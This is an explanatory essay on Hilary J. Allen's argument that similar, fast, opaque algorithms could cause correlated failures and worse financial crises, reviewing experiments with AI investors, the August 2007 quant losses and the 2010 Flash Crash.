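# Hilary J. Allen on machine learning, herding and correlated failure in finance

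## Allen's argument and where it comes from

Hilary J. Allen is a professor at American University Washington College of Law who specialises in financial regulation. She argues that the spread of algorithms through finance could make financial crises more frequent and more severe. She calls this growing delegation of financial decisions to algorithms "driverless finance", by analogy with driverless cars. She makes the argument mainly in *Driverless Finance* (2020), an article in the *Harvard Business Law Review*. Much of the article concerns the risk that firms will act alike. If many firms hand their decisions to a few models, or to models trained on the same data, they may buy, lend and sell in the same way, and so get into trouble at the same time.

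### From legal practice to financial crises

Allen came to study algorithms late, through her work on crises. In a February 2026 radio interview, Bloomberg's *Hilary Allen on Fintech Dystopia*, she described her seven years as a practising lawyer in Sydney, London and New York. She worked on some transactions, usually for banks in leveraged buyouts (purchases of companies with mostly borrowed money). She preferred her other work, advising clients on how to comply with new financial laws such as the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform of 2010 that followed the financial crisis.

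She also took a master's degree in securities and financial regulation at Georgetown University. One of her professors there joined the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had formed to study the causes of the 2008 crisis, and he brought her in for two days a week. She says the work taught her that the causes of a crisis combine across the whole system, so that people who think only about their own corner of it will miss them. It also left her sceptical of talk about innovation. Before 2008, she recalls, the case for leaving complex derivatives unregulated was that they were innovative and that the parties to them were sophisticated. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on that of some other asset.)

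Allen's academic articles from 2013 to 2015 dealt with the meaning of financial stability and the rules that protect it. In 2018 she wrote about high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. She already had an account of how crises spread when she turned to machine learning, and most of the mechanisms in the 2020 article come from it. She argues that algorithms can worsen panics, forced sales and the neglect of rare dangers, all of which are older than computers.

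### Financial stability, systemic risk and machine learning

Allen defines financial stability as a state in which financial institutions and markets work well and can withstand shocks, so that they can keep providing the credit, payments and risk management the rest of the economy needs. Firms may fail and prices may fall in a stable system, as long as those services continue.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. If one bank loses money because its software misjudged a class of loans, and the loss stops with the bank's owners and creditors, it is not a systemic event. But many financial firms rely on short-term debt, which their lenders can soon decline to renew. Lenders who suspect that other banks use the same software may pull back from those banks too, and a sound bank can fail for lack of funding. Allen similarly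 argues that doubt about a technology may be enough to damage confidence in firms where nothing has gone wrong. Much of the eventual harm falls on people who had no part in the decisions. She lists unemployment, poverty, ill health and even early deaths among the effects of past crises.

In machine learning, a program derives its decision rules from data. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone who missed two payments in the past year. A machine learning system instead finds which features in past borrowers' records were associated with default. People still choose the data, but the resulting rules may be hard for anyone to read. Allen calls the older kind of algorithm "predictive" because people can foresee what it will do. "Rule-based" is a clearer term, since machine learning systems also make predictions. In 2020, much of the automated finance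 she described was still rule-based, including most high-frequency trading.

### The five premises

Allen sorts the main dangers under the headings of complexity, speed and correlation. Her argument rests on five premises:

1. A few similar models take over more and more financial decisions. Automated services can take on new customers cheaply, so a handful of platforms may come to dominate a market, and many firms get their machine learning tools from a small number of outside suppliers.
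2. Similar models react alike. Algorithms that learn from the same record of past markets will probably learn much the same responses to them.
3. The models act too fast for people to step in. A program can make a decision and carry it out before its owner or a regulator sees that something is wrong.
4. Crises are too rare for models to learn from.
5. Neither the users of the models nor the supervisors of the firms can reliably predict what the models will do, or explain it afterwards.

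If all this is true, shocks will spread further through an automated financial system, and people will notice them later. Allen is more cautious in her closing sentence, writing that without regulation, crises will "quite possibly become more frequent and severe".

Allen uses "correlation" to cover both the concentration of decisions in a few models and the similarity of those models' reactions. She calls the result "correlation by algorithm". It differs from herding in the economist's strict sense, where market participants imitate one another. Two firms that have never watched each other can sell the same bond on the same morning because they use the same software. In *Regulating the Development of Driverless Finance*, a 2019 CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of her article, Allen explains that spreading money across assets, so that one loss does not wipe out the whole portfolio, protects investors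 only while the assets do not all fall together, and that a few algorithms steering everyone into the same holdings make a joint fall more likely.

Allen argues that speed leaves people too little time to intervene. She adds that faster trading means more trading with more counterparties, which creates more links along which losses can travel. Most of her examples here don't involve machine learning. One is the smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a financial agreement automatically. She imagines a bond that converts into shares the moment a bank's reported capital falls below a set level. With a paper contract, somebody would have time to check whether the reported figure was right. The premise about speed therefore applies to quite simple programs, and would still hold if machine learning turned out to be less important in finance than she expected.

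Allen uses the heading "complexity" for what people cannot predict or cannot explain, a distinction taken from the legal scholar Andrew Tutt. Allen adds the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, which is especially likely when the output suits their financial interest. An investor whose model shows high returns at low risk has little reason to look for a risk the model missed.

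Allen discusses the rarity of crises under complexity, under correlation and again in her proposals. She compares finance with driverless cars, whose makers can pool data from a whole fleet, so that something each driver meets once in ten years appears often in the data. Financial crises come all at once, sometimes decades apart, and leave a model no time to learn how to respond. A model that learns probabilities from calm years will also tend to give too little weight to tail risks, the risks of improbable but very costly events.

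Allen's case is much weaker for a market where only one or two of the three conditions (similarity, speed and opacity) hold. Similar models that act slowly would produce the kind of herding that people have always done without computers. Fast trading by dissimilar models can still cause accidents such as the "mini flash crashes" that Allen mentions, in which the price of a single share moves sharply and recovers within moments. Opacity, the difficulty of predicting or explaining a model, need not start a crash, but it keeps people from seeing the danger beforehand and from correcting it afterwards.

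Allen also worries about how automation affects the culture of financial firms. After 2008, several central banks and regulators tried to change that culture so that staff would think about the harm their risk-taking could do to others. Such a culture relies heavily on pride, shame and the opinion of colleagues. Allen argues that people feel less responsible for a decision that a program made, so automation may undo part of what the regulators achieved.

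### What kind of argument it is

Allen describes her article as a counterpoint to the large existing literature on the benefits of fintech (new financial technology and the businesses built around it). She says she did not intend an even-handed discussion of benefits and drawbacks.

She also concedes that there was little experience to go on. Her case studies were robo-investing (automated investment advice), marketplace lending (online platforms that match borrowers with investors), high-frequency trading and digital tokens. Many such businesses were still too small to have much effect on the financial system, and none, she writes, had yet been through a crisis or a shrinking economy. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, had concluded in 2017 that new fintech products posed no compelling risk to financial stability for the time being. Allen replies that a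 small business can become systemically important very quickly, and that large institutions, whose failure would already be dangerous, were adopting the same tools.

Allen makes two other concessions that bear directly on her premises. Machine learning might reduce some kinds of correlation, because a system that gathers more information about each client could give more individual advice than one relying on the short questionnaires then in use, and could adjust as markets change. Algorithms will also probably do well most of the time, perhaps better than people, who have a poor record of bubbles and panics. Allen gives more weight to the exceptions because a single crisis can do so much harm. The article ends with the hope that regulators and programmers will work together to build a more resilient financial system.

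Allen explains how the harm could come about. She does not measure whether the models firms use are similar enough to cause it, or estimate the chance of a crash. Her explanation may be enough for her purpose, because she favours precautionary regulation, which guards against grave harm before anyone can measure its probability.

### Her views from 2022 to 2026

Allen's 2022 book, *Driverless Finance*, shares the article's title and much of its structure, but covers more ground. It has chapters on risk management, on channelling savings into investment and on payments, and it discusses cryptoassets at length. The book keeps the themes of speed and complexity, adds "coordination", and describes how the three could combine in a massive failure. According to Legal Talk Network's *Regulate cryptocurrencies and fintech products before it's too late, urges author* (2022), which publicised the book,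 Allen hoped to frighten enough people to build momentum for change, and thought a collapse even larger than that of 2008 was possible as AI spread through the industry.

By 2025 she was asking more often whether the technology worked. In *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism*, Allen (2025) attacks the belief that complicated social problems are really engineering problems. In 2020 she had used automation bias to explain why a risk manager might fail to check a model's output, and here she also uses it to explain why people do not ask whether a product solves the problem. She also warns that critics can feed the hype around a technology when they attack its developers' promises and ignore its actual limits. Her online serial *Fintech Dystopia* (2025) argues that fintech and crypto have failed to deliver what they promised, and that much of Silicon Valley's power comes from manipulating the law.

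In an October 2025 commentary, *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*, Allen (2025) raised a separate worry, that a collapse in AI investment could ruin hedge funds that trade with borrowed money and so hurt the banks that lend to them. That danger comes from the prices investors have paid for shares in technology companies, and it would exist even if people made every financial decision themselves.

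Allen told Bloomberg in the February 2026 interview that when she first looked at fintech, she generally accepted "the party line" that the technology was revolutionary and made finance more efficient. Then she realised that the people who said so had something to sell, and she began to study the technology for herself, starting with blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. She did not say which of her writings came before this change. Her 2020 article fits her earlier outlook in one respect, because in it she largely assumed that machine learning would become more capable and spread through finance.

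She now separates two kinds of AI when she discusses automated decisions. She says systems that find patterns in data to classify or predict can be very good, for example at detecting credit card fraud. She objects to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which firms market as a replacement for staff. She says these models make mistakes, and that a person who reviews a machine's draft is less likely to get things right than one who writes the text from scratch. She also objects to online lenders who say that using AI to screen borrowers sets them apart from payday lenders and should exempt them from the same rules. Her claim that language models had "hit a wall" and would become no more accurate has not held up, because the models released since are far more capable.

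Allen did not discuss similar models acting alike in the interview. Near the end she remarked that everything is correlated when things go horribly wrong, but she was speaking of investments in general, and she based her forecast of a coming crisis on market warning signs and deregulation. Her newer doubts about the technology are slightly at odds with her 2020 argument. Firms would presumably give up a system that plainly did not work, whereas the danger in *Driverless Finance* comes largely from systems that work well enough, for long enough, that most firms adopt them. Automation bias could reconcile the two positions, if it leads people to keep trusting a system more than it deserves.

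## Why similar models may act alike

A firm can choose its software sensibly and still add to a shared risk if its competitors have sensibly chosen the same or similar software. Allen's "correlation by algorithm" covers four problems that have different causes and would need different remedies.

### Four kinds of correlation by algorithm

Sound models can react the same way to the same signal. Suppose an inflation report lowers the value of certain bonds, and fifty firms' programs correctly sell them within the same second. Each sale is justified, and the trouble comes only from the sales happening together. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described a small case in the Atlanta Fed's May 2026 panel discussion, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* On prediction markets, people can bet on which words an official will use at a press conference. They bet too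 much on familiar words, so anyone who bet against every word on offer made money. About two hours after the Wall Street Journal reported this, Kedrosky said, many programs written with AI were making the same bets, and the profit disappeared.

Models can also share an error. If several firms' programs underestimate the risk of the same asset, those firms' customers will all hold too much of it. The models' agreement may even look like evidence that they are right.

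Allen points out that a single glitch at a common supplier could affect many otherwise separate firms, even if their models made quite different judgements. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, accordingly treats the variety of models and the concentration of infrastructure as separate variables.

Lastly, a sound firm can lose its lenders' confidence merely because people think it shares another firm's fault, even if its model is nothing like the faulty one. This is why Allen writes of correlation "actual or perceived".

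None of this requires firms to watch each other, as herding in the strict sense does. An investor who sees ten others buy may conclude that they know something, and buy even though her own information suggests otherwise. If enough people do the same, investors can no longer learn anything new from these purchases, and the price can drift away from what the asset is worth. Hiding each firm's trades from the others would stop such imitation, but two programs that had learned the same thing from the same data would still act alike. Collusion differs from both because the parties coordinate and gain by it, for example by keeping prices high. Allen uses "herding" loosely, for almost any correlated behaviour that harms the system.

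### The example of robo-investing

Allen's fullest example is robo-investing. The customer typically fills in an online questionnaire about her finances and how much risk she can bear. The program assigns her one of a few risk profiles, buys the matching portfolio, and adjusts it over time. Allen cites a survey by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, in which most firms had five to eight profiles. So a platform with a million customers might hold only eight different portfolios.

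A human adviser also simplifies, but can ask a follow-up question or notice a misunderstanding. Customers may be less likely to tell a website than a person that they have lost a job or had a child. Allen expects automated advice to spread anyway because it is cheaper, and human advisers may find it hard to compete.

Portfolios may also become similar if platforms share a supplier or if one or two platforms take most of the market. Allen cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who found that two or three companies often capture most of a digital market. Allen also cites a US Treasury report on how a model with more users can perform better and so attract still more users.

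Allen also calls the programs "sticky", meaning that firms are reluctant to change them once they work. A person can change her mind more easily than a firm can rewrite a program, so the portfolios may stay alike after circumstances have changed. Allen worries that a program might miss the first signs that investors are losing faith in an asset and keep recommending it until there is a panic. Customers with the same holdings might then sell, even if the program never advised it.

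Such crowding also undermines the diversification many of the programs rely on, because assets can fall together simply because they have the same owners. An investor who loses money on shares may sell bonds to raise cash, and if everyone owns the same diversified mix of shares and bonds, everyone's bonds fall too. The program's estimate of how shares and bonds move together comes from years when their owners were more varied, so it becomes less reliable as more people follow the program.

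Allen concedes that machine learning could make advice more individual, but she has two replies. Nobody can predict what the programs will do with the extra information about each customer, she writes, and they must still learn what counts as a good or bad financial decision, possibly all from the same record of past markets. Her second point is the better one. A program could know a great deal about two customers, correctly give one a riskier portfolio than the other, and still make the same mistake for both about which assets are risky. Her first point is also compatible with less herding, since models that nobody can predict might turn out to disagree.

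Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey, then his research assistant at MIT, made a similar claim in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). (Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.) "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions", they wrote (quoted in Vereckey, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*). Their example was traffic data, where Google's products dominate. They also feared that standardised chatbots for investment advice could lead customers to herd across an entire asset class.

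Thierry Foucault, a professor of finance at HEC Paris, questioned this reasoning on the Atlanta Fed panel. He said that a single online marketplace now offers more than 4,000 datasets for investors, and that two funds with the same algorithm can receive different signals if they feed it different data. He expected this variety to reduce herding unless fund managers all choose the same data. He also thought herding could increase because algorithms learn from market data that includes other algorithms' trades. The number of datasets for sale shows only that firms could use different data, and most trading models will need the price history that Allen had in mind, whatever else they use.

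### Ten firms and one model

Suppose, as an illustration not taken from Allen, that ten firms each use a model with a 10% chance of underrating some risk. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten firms underrate it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the probability is 10%.

The expected number of firms in error is one in both cases, but the standard deviation of the share of firms in error rises from about 9.5 percentage points to 30. The standard deviation measures how much the share typically differs from its average.

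A supervisor who examined the firms one at a time would find the same 10% risk at each and could miss the difference between independent models and a shared one. Experience could also mislead her, because nothing goes wrong 90% of the time when the firms share a model. With independent models, at least one firm makes the mistake about 65% of the time, so people have many chances to notice it and learn from it.

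Most real cases will lie somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be each firm's chance of error, *n* the number of firms and *r* the correlation between any two firms' errors. The variance of the share in error (the square of its standard deviation) is then

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*].

Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation for the ten firms to about 16 points. Adding firms lowers it only if their models differ. A thousand independent firms would bring it below one point, but it would stay at 30 if they all shared one model. The same formula applies to a portfolio divided equally among *n* similar assets, with the variance of a single asset's return in place of *p*(1 − *p*), so adding assets does little to reduce risk when their returns move together.

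If a better shared model cuts the chance of error to 2%, the expected number of firms in error falls to 0.2, but all ten still fail together 2% of the time. Whether firms should accept that risk depends on how much worse ten simultaneous failures are than ten separate ones, and Allen thinks they are far worse.

The calculation assumes the correlation. Several economists have now run experiments to test whether similar models act alike.

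### AI investors in a run on a fund

In May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) summarised one such test in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues describe the experiments in full in *Ex Machina* (2026). They simulated a mutual fund with fifty investors, thirty of whom had to decide whether to redeem their shares immediately or stay. An investor who redeemed received a payoff of 1. The payoff for staying was higher if the fund's investments were strong, but lower if many others redeemed, because the fund had to sell assets at a discount to pay them.

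The researchers rated the strength of the investments on a scale up to 1. Below 0.5, redeeming was better whatever the others did, and above about 0.77, staying was better whatever they did. Between those values, the better choice depended on how many others redeemed. At 0.6, for example, staying paid 1.2 if nobody redeemed, but only about 0.79 if the other twenty-nine did.

Two kinds of AI played the investors. The first used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept one running score for redeeming and another for staying, and over 500,000 training episodes it increasingly picked the action with the higher score. The second was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which had no practice. The researchers sent it the same written description of the problem once for each investor, and it reasoned its way to an answer.

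When staying carried no risk of default, both the Q-learning programs and the language-model investors chose correctly wherever there was one right answer. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all redeemed below a strength of about 0.56 and all stayed above it. The language-model investors split, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to see that everyone would gain by staying, while some assumed the others would redeem.

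Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default while keeping the average return the same. At a strength of 0.8, for instance, the fund had an 80% chance of paying and a 20% chance of paying nothing. This barely affected the language models, but the Q-learning programs now redeemed at strengths up to roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying was better on average whatever the others did.

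They did so because each default lowered a program's score for staying. Once that score fell below the score for redeeming, the program almost stopped staying, so a score lowered by bad luck had little chance to recover. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. With the learning rate they used, a program with a score of 1.6 for staying would need five defaults in a row before that score fell below 1, the certain payoff from redeeming. Such runs are rare when the fund pays 80% of the time, but training was long enough for some to occur.

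This is good evidence that models can share an error. Thirty programs with separate scores reached the same wrong conclusion because they learned in the same way from the same kind of experience. The programs were not colluding, since they all lost by acting together. The language models are harder to fit into Allen's argument, because even identical models did not reliably act alike. According to the ECB summary, the type of algorithm itself matters to financial stability, and language models are less prone to runs but also less predictable.

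In a further experiment, Anand and colleagues gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. The language models now followed the same rule, redeeming if the reading fell below a certain level. At a strength of 0.55, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed because their readings differed. Without default risk, the Q-learning programs also split in the middle range. This supports Foucault's argument that varied data can keep similar algorithms from moving together. However, the experiments never mixed the two kinds of investor, and a program that chooses between two actions is much simpler than a real trading system.

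### Whether language models follow the crowd

In the US Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested imitation directly by repeating a 2009 laboratory experiment with language models in place of human traders. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw what earlier traders had done, and chose to buy, sell or do nothing. The four models Hansen and Lee tested were two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

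The experiment had two versions. In the first, the price adjusted fully after each trade, so it always paid to follow one's own signal. In the second, the price moved slowly, and it sometimes paid to ignore the signal and follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2026) gave a detailed breakdown in a June 2026 presentation of the same study:

| Share of decisions | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
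|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Of these, clearly followed the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models herded less than people. They never clearly followed the crowd, and when they ignored their own signals they traded against the crowd. But the professionals had rarely followed it either, so there was little herding to remove. The models' independence also came partly from poor reasoning. Most valued the asset from their own signal alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. In the slow-price version, following the crowd would have been more profitable in about 37% of their decisions.

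A bank would probably try to correct such a weakness. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average expected profit rose about fourfold. Firms that tune their models for profit could therefore bring the herding back.

The result is much less informative about correlation by algorithm, and Hansen and Lee state that they did not study the danger of many firms using the same model. Their traders received separate signals, so traders who followed their own signals often acted differently. In the slow-price version, three of the four models followed their signals every time. If such models all received the same signal, as they might from a shared data supplier, they would all make the same trade without imitating each other.

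One variation of the experiment did produce a shared error. Hansen and Lee labelled the good signal red and the bad one green, the reverse of the usual Western associations. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. The result shows how a harmless-looking change can mislead every user of a model at once, though all four models are now old, and Hansen and Lee warn that their findings may not hold for later ones.

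Kedrosky reported less comforting results to the Atlanta Fed conference. He and his colleagues had given language models thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models underreacted to the real crises and overreacted to trivial events. He attributed this to their training text, which was written by people who also judge extremes badly. If he is right, models from different companies could share the fault, since they learn from much the same text.

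In another of Kedrosky's simulations, programs watched the whole market and adapted to one another's trades. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, their trades quickly synchronized and the market went through one crisis after another. Kedrosky called this work purely experimental, and the threshold must depend heavily on how the simulated programs choose their trades. Hansen and Lee's models mostly ignored other traders, while Kedrosky's programs responded to them constantly, which helps explain why the results differ.

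Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, told the same panel that banks should use models from several suppliers, because models from one supplier may repeat the same mistakes. *Machine Spirits* (2026) offers some support for this. In its laboratory experiment with six AI traders over fifty periods, different language models behaved very differently. But variety may not be enough, because *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that even dissimilar AI agents can herd by interacting. It proposes dividing them into groups that face separate environments. Its argument assumes that agents defer to one another more when markets are under stress, which no experiment has yet tested.

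## How speed and rare crises turn similar decisions into a crash

If fifty investors with no debt hold the same shares and the price falls, they all lose money, but none of them has to sell. Similar holdings become dangerous when their owners have borrowed money, because a fall in prices can then force them to sell, and fast trading leaves little time for buyers to step in. Neglect of tail risk helps explain why firms borrow so much.

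### A fire sale in numbers

In an example not taken from Allen, a firm has assets of 100 and debt of 90. Its equity, the part that belongs to its owners, is 10, and it keeps its assets at ten times its equity. Prices then fall by 2%. The assets are now worth 98 and the equity only 8, so the firm can hold no more than 80 in assets. It sells 18, nine times its loss of 2, and uses the money to repay debt.

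If every 100 of sales lowers prices by 2%, one such firm selling 18 lowers the price by a further 0.36% and then has to sell only about 2.6 more. Five identical firms sell 90 between them, which lowers the price by 1.8%, nearly as much as the original fall, and each must then sell another 13. By the time the selling stops, prices are about 6.4% below where they started, compared with 2.4% with a single firm, and each of the five has lost about half its equity.

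Whether similar decisions cause a crash depends heavily on how far each sale moves the price, which depends on how quickly the firms sell. If they sell over a month, investors with cash can notice that the assets are cheap and buy them, but if five programs sell within a minute, only traders already in the market can buy.

Allen describes how a fire sale might begin with a robo-investing platform that adjusts its customers' portfolios without asking. A glitch could make the program sell one type of asset for every customer. Financial institutions that held the same asset might then have to sell other assets to stay solvent, spreading the fall in prices to other markets.

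### Why models neglect rare losses

A firm that expected a 6.4% fall would probably borrow less. Allen gives reasons why its software might not account for one. Programmers who turn a complicated judgement into code tend to keep what they can measure and leave out what is uncertain. In high-frequency trading, extra code for improbable events also slows the program down, so competition discourages firms from adding it. She cites a Financial Stability Board warning that banks could use machine learning to meet capital rules with smaller cash reserves and more debt. A model that understates risk would then also influence how much a bank borrows.

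The models also can't easily learn from experience, because crises are rare. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a database in which the typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crisis years fell at random, a ten-year record from one such country would have about a 79% chance of containing no crisis years.

Some programs learn during training by making random guesses and observing the results. Allen thinks this would not work in financial markets, because they react differently under stress. A random sale that does little harm in a calm month might set off other sales in a panic.

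In an earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson and Uthemann divide risk into two kinds. Statisticians measure exogenous risk from past prices, and AI is very good at this. Endogenous risk comes from market participants reacting to one another, and much of it becomes visible only under extreme stress. In the example above, the first 2% is exogenous and the other 4.4 points are endogenous. A model trained only on years when nobody had to sell would miss most of the fall.

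More crisis data would be of limited help, because each crisis differs in its details and firms change their behaviour in response to the rules that followed the last one. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that AI has the least knowledge to draw on when it is needed most.

Models can also give rare losses too much weight. Anand and colleagues' programs, which learned by trial and error, became too quick to redeem when their training included runs of defaults. Whether a model gives rare losses too little or too much weight may depend on how it learned and which losses happened to occur during its training.

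### Boom and bust in marketplace lending

Procyclicality is the tendency to enlarge both booms and busts. Allen's main example is marketplace lending on platforms such as Prosper and LendingClub. The platform uses an algorithm to approve or reject applications, and offers the approved loans to investors with an interest rate and, at Prosper, a risk rating. Consumers typically borrow around $10,000 and small businesses less than $50,000, often without collateral. The platform earns fees on each loan, so it gains by approving more, while investors get their money back only if borrowers repay.

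In Allen's account, a boom could start when a model fails to account for a trait that many borrowers share, such as working in an industry that did not shrink during the years covered by its training data. Few people could catch the mistake, because investors see little information about individual loans and rely largely on the platform's judgement. A few platforms dominate the market, so credit may also keep going to the same kind of borrower, whereas loan officers at many banks would have disagreed more about whom to lend to.

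Competition could then loosen lending standards further. A model that treats rivals' falling interest rates as information about risk may learn to be more lenient, and the rivals' models may respond in the same way. Allen compares this to two Amazon sellers whose programs each set the price of a book, *The Making of a Fly*, based on the other's price. The price climbed from a few dollars to more than $23 million. However, she gives no example of lending models loosening standards this way. A model that learned only from whether borrowers repaid would have no direct reason to follow its rivals.

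When conditions worsen, the borrowers with the overlooked trait default together. Investors cannot demand their money back early, so Allen accepts that a platform doesn't face the kind of run that can destroy a bank. But investors can all refuse to fund new loans, perhaps only because they doubt the algorithm. One industry participant estimated in 2014 that institutions supplied 80–90% of the money lent through Prosper and LendingClub, so a fairly small number of decisions could remove most of the funding. Many small businesses repay one loan by taking out another, and sound businesses could lose their funding along with weak ones.

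All this could take months and doesn't require fast trading. Allen's main evidence is a 2016 remark by the US Treasury that the industry had developed while interest rates were very low and unemployment was falling, and had not been through a complete credit cycle.

### The losses of August 2007

Two stock market episodes are a better test of the claim about speed. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The worst losses were mostly at "market-neutral" funds, which used quantitative models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would largely cancel out.

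Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, probably because of trouble outside the stock market. The sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Some of those funds then sold to reduce their debt, which caused further losses and sales.

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated them. They built portfolios from five well-known measures, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, and found signs that funds had begun to sell in July. They also used trading records to simulate a simple form of market-making, which means buying what others are eager to sell and selling what they are eager to buy. This strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. Khandani and Lo infer that market-makers reduced the money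 they were willing to risk from 8 August, just when the funds most needed someone to trade with. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and tentative. If it is right, it closely matches the fire-sale example and supports Allen's view that similar portfolios are dangerous when their owners have borrowed. It gives much less support to her claim about speed. The main losses built up over four days, which gave managers time to think, and many sold anyway because they needed to cut their debt. The explanation also doesn't require machine learning, since the measures Khandani and Lo used came from academic research of the 1980s and 1990s.

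### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May took minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on it by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in about twenty minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time.

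*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's commentary on the report, identifies the fault in this design. The program's own sales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made it sell faster. High-frequency traders added to the volume by passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a derivatives trade press report by FOW. The program was designed as if heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more sales, but there were hardly any lasting buyers.

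By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini's price steadied when trading resumed. But many individual shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

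Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade during regular market hours on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell, while slower market-makers did. The two groups together never held a net position above 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. So the fast traders did not start the crash, but they could not absorb such a large sale either.

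Even on ordinary days, these traders tended to trade just before the price changed. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's offer, but 55% of those made immediately before the price fell. Their large share of trading was therefore a poor guide to how much they would buy when someone else badly needed to sell.

The episode supports Allen on speed, because an already nervous E-mini market lost nearly all its buyers in thirteen minutes. It supports her less on similarity, because a single seller set off the fall using a very simple rule and no machine learning. No chain of indebted firms had to keep selling afterwards, which helps explain why prices recovered so soon. Allen acknowledges that trading glitches had not yet done irreversible damage to the financial system. She fears the combination of this speed with similar portfolios and heavy debt, which did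 not fully occur in either episode.

### Calmer markets and worse crises

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make most days calmer and the worst days more extreme. In their account, a financial firm tries to make as much profit as it can on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day it tries to survive. When a shock hits, it must either stay in the market or run, by selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing money from other firms.

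If an AI system classifies the shock as minor, its best choice is to stay in the market and perhaps buy what has become cheap. If many systems did this, prices would stop falling, and a shock that might once have caused a crisis would pass. If the system calculates that its firm is in danger, it should sell before the others do, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann think a run that used to take days or weeks could then happen in minutes or hours. Firms that buy their analysis from the same few suppliers would also find it easier to predict what the others will do, so they might run sooner.

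Many of Allen's examples depend on a mistake, such as a glitch, a misjudged loan or an overlooked risk. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, by contrast, each system may correctly choose what is best for its owner, and the crisis comes from all of them doing so at once. More accurate models would correct the mistakes but would not remove the incentive to run first.

Their argument is theoretical, and they say that no notable crisis of this kind has yet occurred. Experiments by Anand and colleagues support part of it. Their trial-and-error programs switched together from staying to redeeming, but their language models did not. Speed also matters less while people still approve the decisions. Danielsson said in December 2025 that people still did so in much of finance, but that firms were moving towards systems that act while a person only supervises.

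### Whether the defences built after 2008 would hold

After 2008, regulators strengthened several defences against crises, and Allen argues that automation could weaken them. Capital rules require banks to fund themselves partly with equity, so that they can absorb losses without a fire sale. The required amount depends partly on how risky each type of asset appears to be. If the risk estimates miss the new correlations that shared algorithms create, a bank could meet the rule with too little equity.

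Stress tests estimate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical disaster, such as a deep recession. Allen doubts that scenarios based on past crises can reveal much about an automated system that has never been through one. The events of August 2007 give her some support. The trouble probably came from outside the stock market, and a test that covered only a general fall in share prices would have made market-neutral funds look safe.

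Central banks have sometimes stopped a panic by speaking confidently to people, but Allen also wonders whether algorithms would even recognise a bail-out or a guarantee as good news. This worry is now less serious for language models, which can at least read the announcement. It still applies to a program that takes in only prices and was trained on data that included no rescues. Danielsson and Uthemann add that a firm's AI might have sold everything before its owner could answer a call from the chair of the Federal Reserve.

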